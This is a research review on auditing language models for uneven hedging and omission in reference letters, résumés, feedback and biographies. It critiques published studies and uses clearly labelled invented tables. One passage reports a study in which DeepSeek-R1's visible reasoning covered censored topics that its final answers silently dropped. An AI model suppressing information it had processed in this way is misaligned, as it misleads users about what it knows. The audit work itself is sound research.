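A judge model can find the word "appears" in Anna's letter, but it can't determine from the letter alone whether the hedge is fair. Her CV doesn't show how her colleagues feel, so a careful writer might hedge that claim about anyone. Hedging is uneven only if the model hedges one claim and states another outright when both have equally good support. An auditor can find an omission, such as Anna's two missing articles, only by comparing the letter with the CV. To measure either hedges or omissions, the auditor needs a record of the claims the model could have made and how strong the evidence for each was.

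### Doubt, politeness and accuracy

People hedge for different reasons. In "She may have led the trial", the hedge expresses doubt. In an example from *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (2023), a tutor helps another student with an equation and says "I think" and "could" instead of "should". The tutor knows the next step and hedges to avoid sounding bossy. In "The drug helped most patients", the word "most" is part of the finding, not a sign of doubt or politeness, and removing it would make the sentence false.

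Language models also hedge in ways that resemble politeness. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined replies to posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions and found that models hedged more when they disagreed with the user, fully or in part, than when they agreed. If two groups of users tend to hold different opinions, a model could hedge more with one group because it disagrees with that group more often. To rule this out, the auditor has to give users in both groups the same opinion.

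The effect of a hedge in a reference letter depends on whether it applies to praise or criticism. "She appears to be talented" weakens a compliment, while "She could perhaps be more organised" softens a criticism and helps the candidate, so an auditor should count hedged praise and hedged criticism separately.

### Finding hedges with lists and in context

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, published a complete list of hedges with weights. Phrases such as "unclear" and "arguably" count 3, "might", "perhaps" and "appears to" count 2, and "often", "usually" and "may" count 1. The score is the weighted total divided by the number of words:

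hedging density = Σ (weight × count) ÷ words

A 200-word text with one "appears to" and one "often" would score (2 + 1) ÷ 200 = 0.015.

Anna's letter scores zero on the list because the list's entry "appears to" does not match the letter's "appears well liked". The list also gives "insufficient" the highest weight, so the blunt criticism "She has insufficient experience" would count as a strong hedge. Trained software also makes errors, and the hedge detector used in *Traits of a Leader* (2025) had an F1 score of 67.2% after training on sentences from Wikipedia.

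Judge models can take context into account if the instructions specify what to exclude. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores hedging from 0 to 4 and excludes filler that places no real limit on certainty. Javed, Yanni and colleagues went further in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) and sorted answers by what the extra material did. They asked models whether people of a given nationality or ethnic group should have a particular human right. An answer counted as hedging if it referred to an opposing view, even if it played that view down or only implied it. It did not count if it mentioned the opposing view only to refute it, described how well a country protects the right, or raised a philosophical limit that would apply to anyone.

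These exclusions matter because descriptions of legal or practical protection accounted for 67% of the answers that Javed and colleagues classed as non-hedging. A judge that lacked the exclusions would probably have counted many of these answers as hedges, and might have done so most often for countries with poor human rights records.

### Comparing claims with equal support

For letters, the auditor can list every claim about the candidate, mark whether the CV documents it, and calculate the share of claims that the model hedges. Counting per claim is better than counting per word, because a letter with more claims gives the model more opportunities to hedge. The auditor must also count documented and undocumented claims separately, as these invented totals show.

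| Claims in the letters | Adam: hedged | Anna: hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Documented in the CV | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Not documented | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| All | 18 of 100 (18%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

The model hedges equally often for both candidates when the evidence is equally good. It appears almost twice as doubtful about Anna in the bottom row because it makes more claims about her that her CV doesn't support. The letters are therefore uneven because of which claims the model selects.

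Human rights are a convenient test case because the Universal Declaration applies to everyone, so the claim that a group has a given right is equally well supported for every group. Javed and colleagues tested seven models with 4,738 prompts covering 205 identities. In four of the models, hedging and the failure to give a clear yes depended significantly on the group named in the prompt. The group's identity had a stronger effect than signs of conflict, a lack of statehood or economic conditions, and the disparity persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

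One of their examples shows how hard it is to make support exactly equal. When asked whether a persecuted minority should have the right to return to its country, a model said yes and cited international law. When asked the same question about people from another country, it listed arguments for and against, many of them about an expelled minority whose citizenship the government disputes. The right is the same, but the second question involves a real dispute about who holds it. The labels also have a weakness, because the researchers checked their instructions against human ratings using one Gemini model, then used two smaller models for the final labelling.

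*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares actions instead of rights, using 5,600 pairs of prompts that present legally equivalent actions by different countries. All seven open-weight models treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the difference came from models refusing, or rejecting the premise, for only one country in a pair, so the result doesn't measure wording alone.

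### Who gets more hedges

Hedging can affect how others judge a person. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models graded interview answers, giving confident ones an average of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. The candidates did the hedging in that study, but the difference in scores is a reason to test whether models hedge more about some people than about others.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Users introduced themselves as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used 22 hedges in its 30 answers to younger US-born men and 12 in its answers to older US-born women. (The paper describes its figures as rates per 100 words, but they are all multiples of 1/30, so they are probably averages per answer.)

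The p-value for this difference is 0.012, but the researchers made 28 comparisons for each model and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The two groups also differ in age and gender. Across all eight groups, GPT-4 averaged 0.68 hedges per answer for younger users and 0.48 for older ones, compared with 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women. If the effect is real, it is mostly due to age, and career advice may reasonably depend on experience.

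Veldanda's design controls the content more tightly. Each prompt stated a decision, such as turning down a loan application, and asked the model only to explain it. Changing the person's name or another demographic detail in 80 prompts gave 400 pairs across five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference in hedging density had a Cohen's d (the mean divided by the standard deviation) of 0.81, which the paper calls large.

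That figure is weak evidence of bias because Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference. An absolute difference is above zero whenever two texts have different scores, whatever the reason. If the demographic details had no effect, and the differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, d would still be about 1.3. Veldanda did not use a paraphrase as a control or report which groups received more hedges. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics did not significantly reduce the differences in hedging, as we would expect if the differences came from ordinary variation in wording.

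### Whether a model's impression of the user predicts hedging

The way a user writes may also affect how much a model hedges. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked inside three small open-weight models for patterns that correspond to how warm or competent a user seems. They had each model write sample messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict those traits from the model's internal activations. When human readers compared pairs of messages, their judgments mostly matched the intended traits.

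Deas and McKeown applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations and counted hedging terms in the models' responses. All three models hedged more when the probe gave a lower probability that the user was competent. According to their regression, responses to a user rated certainly competent would contain 50% to 69% fewer hedging terms than responses to a user rated certainly incompetent. Higher warmth ratings were associated with less hedging in one model and more in another, and had no clear relationship with hedging in the third.

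This is a correlation, and the analysis controlled only for message and response length. A vague question may make the user seem less competent and also be harder to answer with certainty, so the extra hedges could be accurate. The count also included "weasel" words, which make vague claims, and "peacock" words, which exaggerate and so are closer to the opposite of a hedge.

In a separate test, the probes gave lower competence scores to texts in African American Language than to matched texts in mainstream American English. Together, the two findings suggest that speakers of African American Language might receive more hedged answers, but Deas and McKeown did not test this directly. An auditor could test it by asking the same clear question in both dialects and comparing the hedges in the answers.

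### Building a checklist of facts

Trix and Psenka counted missing content through their category of "letters of minimal assurance", but the three elements they expected were broad. A checklist of specific facts can show exactly what a model leaves out. The list can come from three sources.

| Source of the list | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The record in the prompt | Reference letters, summaries | It gives trivial and important facts the same status. |
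| Experts | Biographies, accounts of a dispute | Experts may share a point of view. |
| The pooled content of many outputs | Topics without an agreed record | It misses any fact that every output leaves out. |

To build a pooled list, the auditor collects outputs from several models, extracts each distinct fact and checks that it is true.

Coders then mark each fact as present, absent or played down. A letter plays down a fact if it mentions the fact but understates it. For example, "was involved in the trial" and "was part of the team that ran the trial" both play down "led the trial". The manual should give examples for each kind of fact, because coders will disagree about "played down" more than about the other two labels. The mention rate is the share of letters that include the fact.

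Suppose an auditor writes 100 CVs, each containing one fact of each of ten kinds, and asks a model to write two letters of about 150 words from each CV, one for Adam and one for Anna. The table shows how many of the 100 letters for each name state each kind of fact in full and how many play it down. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of fact | Adam: in full | Adam: played down | Anna: in full | Anna: played down |
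|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led a project | 82 | 8 | 58 | 24 |
| Published in a leading journal | 85 | 5 | 70 | 12 |
| Won a grant | 60 | 5 | 44 | 8 |
| Designed a method | 50 | 10 | 36 | 14 |
| Won a prize | 55 | 3 | 50 | 4 |
| Supervised students | 40 | 5 | 46 | 4 |
| Taught a course | 42 | 6 | 48 | 4 |
| Organised a seminar | 20 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Helped colleagues | 18 | 4 | 38 | 2 |
| Kept careful records | 14 | 3 | 22 | 4 |

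The letters for both candidates mention 5.2 facts on average, but Adam's mention more of the five research achievements at the top (3.6 compared with 3.2), and Anna's mention more of the other five (2.0 compared with 1.6). A simple count would miss this difference. Using the "played down" label also shows a difference that mention rates would mostly miss. The letters mention Adam's leadership 90 times and Anna's 82 times, a gap of 8 points. They state it in full 82 times for Adam and 58 times for Anna, a gap of 24 points, with a margin of error of about 12 if the letters are independent.

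As with other categories, the auditor should decide in advance whether to test the facts individually or in groups, such as research and teaching.

### How a length limit can create a false difference

A different model might mention all ten facts in every letter, using 20 words for each, but start Adam's letters with the five research achievements and Anna's with the other five facts. Every complete letter would have 200 words, and every mention rate would be 100%. If the auditor's software cut off each output at 100 words, Adam's letters would contain all his research achievements and Anna's would contain none of hers. The cut would cause this apparent omission, but the model would still order the facts differently, which is worth reporting as a difference in salience.

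A limit on output length may similarly have affected one of Veldanda's results, in which Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Veldanda capped the output at 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed the model's reasoning before scoring the text. If the reasoning counted toward the cap and was long, it would have left little room for the explanation.

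A request for a 100-word letter is different, because the model can adjust the content to fit. If it drops Anna's research to meet the limit, the omission is real, although it may occur only when space is short. An auditor should check that every letter has a proper ending and set any technical cap well above the expected length. If one candidate's letters tend to be longer, comparing pairs of similar length shows whether the content differs for reasons other than length. Cutting the longer letters to match would again remove content that the model had included.

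### What people leave out

A pattern of omission can reveal what no single sentence does. *Stereotyping by Omission* (Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues, 2012) tested this with people who all had the same facts. In the first of its five studies, students read about a classmate called Pat, who in one version often made unintelligent comments but treated others kindly. The students rated how likely they were to describe Pat in various ways to a casual acquaintance, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 6 (extremely likely). "Nice" scored 5.50 and "nice but stupid" 2.10. When Pat was intelligent but unkind, "smart" scored 4.94 and "smart but mean" 3.47.

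Students were also more willing to include the negative half when they imagined describing Pat to themselves than to an acquaintance. In the third study, the researchers had students write their own descriptions and asked other people how much each one revealed about Pat's warmth or competence. An auditor could use the same method when a checklist of facts is too narrow, by asking coders how much a letter reveals about a candidate's ability rather than how favourable it is.

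The fourth study compared how Princeton students described ten ethnic and national groups in 1932, 1950, 1967 and the 2000s. Students chose from the same 84 adjectives each time. In 1932, the words they chose most often for African Americans and Turks included strongly negative ones about competence. By the 2000s, the most common words for these groups were no longer about competence. Bergsieker and colleagues interpret this as omission, since students had stopped mentioning the negative trait without replacing it with a positive one.

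The interpretation is plausible, though silence could also mean that the students no longer held a view. Some positive traits disappeared too. In the 2000s, the top words for African Americans no longer included any about warmth, and those for the Irish no longer included any about competence, although the words about these qualities had been positive in 1932. This matters for an audit because a group can receive only praise while one quality is always missing. Readers may notice the gap, as Kervyn, Bergsieker and Fiske found in *The innuendo effect* that listeners draw negative conclusions about the quality a speaker leaves out.

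### What models leave out

Some models display their reasoning before they answer, which auditors can compare with the output. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which the Chinese authorities had censored articles. The model refused or returned a blank response for 12 of them. A test for refusals would have missed another 72, about 11%, for which the reasoning included keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none.

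The researchers also asked about 20 uncensored topics unrelated to China and found no such cases. That comparison is weak on its own, because if the true rate there were also 11%, the chance of finding none in 20 would be about 9%. But answers on the sensitive topics also kept a significantly smaller share of the keywords overall than answers on the uncensored ones.

A second analysis is harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as what R1 should have written. R1's actual answers lacked words such as "transparency" and "government", which fits political suppression. They also lacked "dimension" and "core", which V3 may simply use more often than R1. The auditor would need to run the same comparison on many neutral topics to distinguish suppression from differences in style.

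The method could be adapted to reference letters. If the reasoning notes that Anna led the trial and the letter doesn't mention it, the model processed the fact and left it out later. If both omit the fact, the comparison is not informative, since the model may have dropped it earlier. Qiu and colleagues found a hint of this earlier omission for historical topics, where about a quarter of prompts led to suppression even though the answers were generally close to the reasoning.

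Summaries have the clearest reference point, because the source text contains everything the summary should reflect. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- a claim about a specific group or number of people becomes a claim about people in general;
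- a result in the past tense moves into the present;
- a description of a result becomes a recommendation.

Each change removes a hedge by omitting a limit that the researchers had placed on their claim. Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

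The change of tense is a strict criterion, since some writers use the present tense for results by convention. All ten models are now dated. The study also measured how often models drop qualifications in general, which is not evidence of uneven framing. An auditor could test for uneven framing by taking studies with equally cautious conclusions, some favouring each side of a dispute, and checking whether the model drops the caution more often for one side.

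### The objection that every text omits almost everything

A 150-word letter leaves out nearly everything about a person's career, so an audit that searched each letter for something missing would always find an omission. An audit with a checklist fixed in advance avoids this problem by looking for differences that recur across many matched CVs, so a single omission has very little effect on the result. In the invented audit, Adam's letters fail to mention his careful record-keeping 83% of the time, but that rate alone is not a sign of unfairness.

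The result still depends on which facts the auditor lists. An auditor who included only the five research achievements would correctly find that the model disadvantages Anna on those facts, and one who included only the other five would correctly find that it disadvantages Adam on those. The auditor should therefore publish the rates for the complete list and, before collecting any letters, ask people who hire for such posts how much each fact matters.

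## What audits of model-written letters, résumés and biographies found

Researchers who audit how models write about people have mostly counted words or classified sentences, and few have checked the texts against a list of facts. The earliest audits, from 2023, found that ChatGPT described men in more agentic terms than women. Audits of newer models have mostly found small gender gaps or none. But the newer audits also used different prompts, names and sometimes languages, so the difference in results may not be due to better models.

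### Letters with and without a supplied biography

In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan and colleagues had models write reference letters in two ways. In the first, the prompt gave ChatGPT almost no information, for instance only that Kelly was a 22-year-old female student at UCLA. They collected 120 of these letters and compared how often words from nine lists appeared in letters for men and for women. An odds ratio above 1 means the words were more common in letters for men. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.08 for ability words, 1.06 for standout words, 0.91 for communal words and 0.84 for words about personal life. Wan and colleagues call these associations significant but report no test or confidence interval, and a ratio as close to 1 as 1.06 could easily arise by chance in 120 letters.

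In the second, each prompt contained a biography from Wikipedia, with names and genders swapped so that a man and a woman had the same career. The prompts produced 6,028 usable letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, an early open-weight model. Software then labelled each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal.

Letters for men had a larger share of agentic sentences. The t-statistics were 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, but they are large mainly because there were so many letters. If half the letters were for each gender, ChatGPT's gap in standard deviations was

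10.47 × √(2 ÷ 3,014) ≈ 0.27,

and Alpaca's was 0.26. Statisticians usually call gaps of this size small. If someone drew one of ChatGPT's letters for a man and one for a woman at random, the man's would have the larger share of agentic sentences about 58% of the time. The labels were also unreliable, since this is the classifier that later scored only 66% on new sentences.

The adjectives that best separated letters for women from letters for men don't fit a single stereotype. ChatGPT used "warm", "emotional" and "stunning" more for women, and "respectful", "humble", "generous" and "kind" more for men. Alpaca used "reliable", "punctual" and "dependable" more for men, and "impeccable" and "remarkable" more for women. This reverses the pattern in letters written by people, where words for diligence are more common for women and words for outstanding ability are more common for men. A further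 test did link the words to gender stereotypes, but Wan and colleagues ran it only on words they had already picked out as possibly stereotypical.

The researchers also looked for bias in details that the models invented. They used another model to check whether the biography supported each sentence, and treated unsupported sentences as invented. In one pair of letters about a comedian, ChatGPT gave the woman an "infectious personality" and the man "natural comedic talent". In letters for women, the invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letter, and in letters for men they were more positive. The paper concludes from this that the models amplify bias when they invent details.

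The paper's p-values suggest a simpler explanation. In all six combinations of model and style, the invented sentences differed from the whole letter in the same direction for both genders. The tests were one-sided, so a p-value near 1 indicates a strong effect in the opposite direction. The test of whether ChatGPT's invented sentences about men were more agentic than the whole letter gave a p-value of 1.00, so those sentences were less agentic, as they were for women. To show that invention adds to the bias, an auditor would have to compare the gender gap in invented sentences with the gap in supported ones.

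### The same names with different prompts

In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Deanna Kaplan and her team tested whether the gap depends on the request. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for letters for the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female US names of the past century. The prompts gave a name and a purpose but no facts about the person. They preregistered their hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests. The table shows which names received more agentic words.

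| Purpose of the letter | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | No difference | No difference |
| A career award | Male names | Female names |
| An award for a kind colleague | Male names | Female names |

The longer prompts added a few details, such as specifying that the career award was for an "outstanding biological scientist". An auditor who used only the short prompts would have concluded that ChatGPT favours men on this measure, but the longer prompts gave the opposite result.

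Other differences were more consistent. With five of the six prompts, letters for female names contained more social words and scored higher on "clout", LIWC's measure of how authoritative a text sounds. With four of the six, they contained more personal pronouns. All three differences could partly reflect a habit of writing "she" where a man's letter repeats his name, because LIWC counts "she" as a social word and the clout score rises with social words.

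Kaplan and her team then requested 100 letters for Mary and 100 for James with the short career-award prompt. Letters for female names as a group had contained fewer agentic words with this prompt, but Mary's letters contained more than James's, so one name for each gender is too few to measure a gender difference.

### Agency by gender and race

Wan and Chang applied their improved sentence classifier to biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors written by GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their 5,400 prompts gave a person's name, gender, race and details such as an occupation, but no career history. All three models wrote more agentically about men in all three kinds of text.

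The paper reports the gaps as variances, which are hard to interpret. For GPT-3.5's letters, the variance between the genders was 43.56, which corresponds to a gap of √(2 × 43.56) ≈ 9.3 points on the paper's scale. That scale doubles differences in the share of agentic sentences, so the gap in the share itself is about 4.7 percentage points. Across the nine combinations of model and text type, the gaps in this share range from about 3 to 6 points.

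Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than human writers, but for biographies the difference is slight at most. The gap was about 5 points in human-written biographies, compared with 4.4 for GPT-3.5, 5.5 for Mistral and 4.3 for Llama 3. For letters, they had no human-written texts and instead used ChatGPT's letters from the 2023 study, which had a smaller gap than the new ones. Because ChatGPT wrote those letters from supplied biographies, the result suggests that models write more evenly when they have facts to work with, but it doesn't show how models compare with human writers.

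The models also tended to write less agentically about people of colour than about White people. In reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Black women had the lowest scores of any group of professors. Wan and Chang describe the bias against people who belong to two disadvantaged groups as especially severe. Their figures suggest that the two gaps mostly just add up. If they did so exactly, the variance across the eight combinations of gender and race would be

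(4 × gender variance + 6 × race variance) ÷ 7.

For GPT-3.5's letters, the sum is 31.8 and the reported variance is 32.2. In all nine cases, the sum accounts for 89% to 99% of the reported variance, so an extra penalty could account for little of it.

Telling the models to show no bias in agency lowered the overall variance in four of the nine cases and raised it in five. In GPT-3.5's letters, the gender variance fell from 43.56 to 3.15, but the race variance rose from 8.02 to 51.36.

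### Newer letters and résumés

Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, applied Kaplan's word lists to a newer model. In October 2025 they gave ChatGPT-5 thirty pairs of prompts for letters to training programmes in orthopaedic surgery. Both prompts in a pair described the same relationship between the writer and the applicant, but one named the applicant Hannah and the other Eric. Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's. Communal words made up 0.88% of Eric's and 0.86% of Hannah's.

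Hannah's letters contained more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication, but this is weak evidence for Mao and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" gender differences. They ran 30 tests, not counting two for openly gendered words, so they should have expected one or two false positives, and none of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. When they repeated the experiment with an applicant called Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared. A new one appeared in "prosocial" words, which had been equally common in the first experiment.

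The study found no significant difference in agentic words. Its published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.27 percentage points, or 0.8 words in a 307-word letter. Letters contained about 6.5 agentic words on average, so a gap of more than about one word per letter is unlikely, at least for these two names. Guey and colleagues, who included GPT-5.2 in their test of reference letters, also found differences that mostly cancelled out.

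*Contaminated Collaboration*, which classifies sentences instead of counting words, also found a small gap. In essays written from a neutral prompt, an average of 61.0% of sentences were agentic when the subject was a man and 59.1% when the subject was a woman. The difference has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it could be zero. With a prompt designed to produce bias, the figures were 63.1% and 28.8%. A model that describes men and women similarly under a neutral prompt may therefore still write biased text when a user's request is biased.

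*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026) used word lists to compare German résumés written by language models. It found no consistent gender difference in agentic or communal words, though it did find another difference. The study combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and three sizes of Qwen 3 each wrote a résumé for all 1,200 combinations.

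The researchers then deleted names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether each résumé had originally carried a man's or a woman's name. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for the 8B version of Qwen, compared with 50% for random guessing. When it had to guess whether the original name was German or Turkish, its accuracy was at or near chance, at 50.0%, 52.1% and 50.0%.

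Most of the gender signal came from a few words. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann* (literally "specialist man") and Gemini tended to use *Profi* ("pro"). The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with its female form, *Fachfrau*, but left *Fachkraft* as a separate word.

### Why the results differ

| Audit | Models | Facts in the prompt | Measure | Gender difference |
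|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | ChatGPT, Alpaca | A biography | Sentence classifier | More agentic for men, by about a quarter of a standard deviation |
| Kaplan | ChatGPT-3.5 | None | Word lists | Agentic gap changes direction with the prompt |
| Wan and Chang | GPT-3.5, Mistral, Llama 3 | Basic details such as occupation | Sentence classifier | 3 to 6 points more agentic for men |
| Mao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | How the writer knows the applicant | Word lists | No agentic or communal gap detected |
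| Leininger and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3 | A long questionnaire | Word lists | No consistent agentic or communal gap |

The table is weak evidence of improvement because the audits with the clearest gaps used classifiers, while the two newest used word lists. Word lists had already given mixed results for ChatGPT in 2023, so their null result for ChatGPT-5 is not much of a change. The small gap in *Contaminated Collaboration* is better evidence because it comes from a classifier, though that study used a different task.

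The amount of information in the prompt also matters, because a model given no facts has to invent them. But the German profiles each contained about 95 answers, including the personal and social skills the applicant chose. When a résumé mostly restates those answers, the model has little room to make one person sound more ambitious than another.

Language affects both the text and the measure. German writers have to choose between *Fachmann* (male), *Fachfrau* (female) and *Fachkraft* (gender-neutral), whereas English writers can use "specialist" for anyone. The German word lists come from a tool for checking job advertisements and may miss the words that matter in a résumé.

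The newest models in these audits of letters and résumés date from late 2025. The most direct test of whether the early gaps persist would be to give a current model Kaplan's six prompts with the same 200 names, producing 1,200 letters, and analyse them with both her word lists and a sentence classifier. Repeating the 2023 experiment with the same biographies would then show whether the result holds when the model has facts about the person.

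### What a null result on word lists can hide

Word counts can miss implied evaluation, and the checklist example gives a way to estimate how likely that is. In that invented audit, 82 of Adam's 100 letters stated in full that he had led a project, compared with 58 of Anna's. If the word list includes "led" and the letters are otherwise equally agentic, Anna's letters would contain an average of 0.24 fewer agentic words than Adam's.

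That is far below the margin of 0.8 words in Mao's study. If letters varied as much as they did in that study, an auditor would need about 650 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. An auditor who instead coded whether each letter says the candidate led a project would need only about 54 letters for each candidate. A word count will miss the difference if "led" is not on the list, however many letters the auditor collects.

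The German study shows that word lists can miss a real difference, but not that the difference was evaluative. *Fachkraft* and *Fachmann* mean roughly the same thing. *Profi* may sound a little more impressive than *Fachkraft*, though the researchers treat the words as near-equivalents. They could merge these words and retrain the classifier. If its accuracy fell to 50%, this kind of word choice would explain everything it had detected. If its accuracy stayed well above that, they could then read the sentences that revealed the gender.

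None of the five audits in the table checked whether the models left out different facts about men and women. The designs of Wan and colleagues and of Leininger and colleagues would allow this check, because each letter or résumé has a source text that is the same for both genders.

### Feedback on essays and clinical text

Audits of workplace performance reviews written by current models are hard to find. The closest equivalent is feedback on schoolwork, where researchers can keep the work identical and change only the description of the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama models give feedback on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They added a sentence such as "The student is Black / African American" to the prompt and compared the wording of the feedback.

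Feedback for students labelled Black contained more words like "great", "excellent" and "powerful", and fewer like "unclear", "evidence" and "claim". Feedback for girls used "love", "appreciate" and "wonderful" more often, and asked them less often to be specific or explain. Students labelled Hispanic got more comments on their English. The feedback for Black students and girls gave them less help improving their arguments, and may imply that the model expected less of them, even though it would score as kinder on a sentiment measure.

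To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of feedback for each group and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up. Words typical of feedback for Black students made up 1.0% of the feedback for students with no label, 1.4% for those labelled White and 2.9% for those labelled Black. Words typical of feedback for girls made up 5.7% of the feedback for boys and 6.7% for girls. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback. The lists also depended on the topic. For race and gender, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both essay questions.

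The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the differences. The researchers asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then stated the student's race, which implies that race is relevant to those needs. When they replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for gender. Across six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback changed more when the input only hinted at a gender than when it stated one. The study measured the overall distance between two pieces of feedback, which shows that they differ but not which student the model treated better. Its baseline was the variation between repeated runs on the same essays, and any small change to the input might produce more variation than that, as with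 the medical questions that Yang and colleagues paraphrased.

Results for clinical text are also mixed. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes one study in which GPT's healthcare texts for different racial groups were about equally positive and subjective. In another, GPT-3.5 made up parts of patients' histories, with differences by race. The two studies used different tasks, but they illustrate how texts for different racial groups could score alike on tone and still differ in content.

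### How models describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how 19 models described the same 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. The prompt was simply "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with the name changed for each person. In a new conversation, the same model then read its description and rated what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

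Ratings from the 19 models, all now dated, varied with the language of the prompt and the developer's region. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and environmental protection, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Buyl and colleagues compared these two because they were furthest apart, so their difference is not typical of American models.

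The main weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions. Two models could write equally neutral descriptions of a politician and then rate them differently. Having the same panel of judge models rate every description would separate differences in the descriptions from differences in how models rate them. A five-point rating also doesn't show what a model praised or left out.

Buyl and colleagues avoid calling any model biased because they doubt that a neutral standard exists. Their results show that models differ, but not which ones are uneven, and they did not try to identify the cause of the differences. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Bladon also reports that the language of the prompt amplifies this bias.

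A model's choice of whom to mention is also evaluative. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, found that models often name authoritarian leaders as role models, even when the context isn't political. An audit that supplies the names, as Buyl's did, can't measure this choice.

AI-written encyclopedias such as xAI's Grokipedia would allow a similar audit of biographies that people actually read. Each article could be compared with the Wikipedia article on the same person, though Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline. Wan and Chang cite earlier research that found negative bias in the wording of its articles about women. Checking both articles against a combined list of their facts would show what each leaves out, without treating either as the standard.

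## Testing whether framing changes what people conclude or write

An audit can find a difference in wording that is frequent and easy to code but has no effect on readers. The German résumés may be an example, since an employer might treat a *Fachkraft* and a *Fachmann* alike. Conversely, a phrase that appears in only one letter in fifty could get an applicant rejected.

Researchers sometimes assume that framing affects readers instead of testing it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models, all now dated, summarise product reviews and news interviews. The summary's tone (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. They count these changes as bias-inducing because earlier psychology research found that framing affects decisions, and they acknowledge assuming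 the same here. But most of the changes were to or from neutral, and fewer than 1% of the interview summaries turned a positive source negative or the reverse. Measuring how many readers would decide differently requires an experiment that gives different people different versions of a summary.

### Doubt raisers in front of professors

Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, ran such an experiment on doubt raisers, phrases that make a reader hesitate about a candidate. They first reanalysed the 624 psychology letters in which they had earlier counted agentic and communal words, this time reporting that the letters covered 174 applicants. Three coders read the letters with names and other signs of gender removed. Letters for women contained an average of 0.69 doubt raisers and letters for men 0.55. Similar shares had at least one (54%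 for women and 51% for men), but 13% of the women's letters had two or more, compared with 7% of the men's. The overall difference remained significant after they controlled for publications, honours, teaching and other parts of the applicants' records.

In the second study, 305 professors from various fields each read a one-page letter for a junior research post. The letters differed only in the applicant's gender and one sentence after the introduction. The professors rated the applicant's competence in research and teaching from 1 to 7.

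| Kind | Letters for women | Letters for men | What the sentence in the experiment said | Research rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | Will be "a solid independent researcher" | 3.78 |
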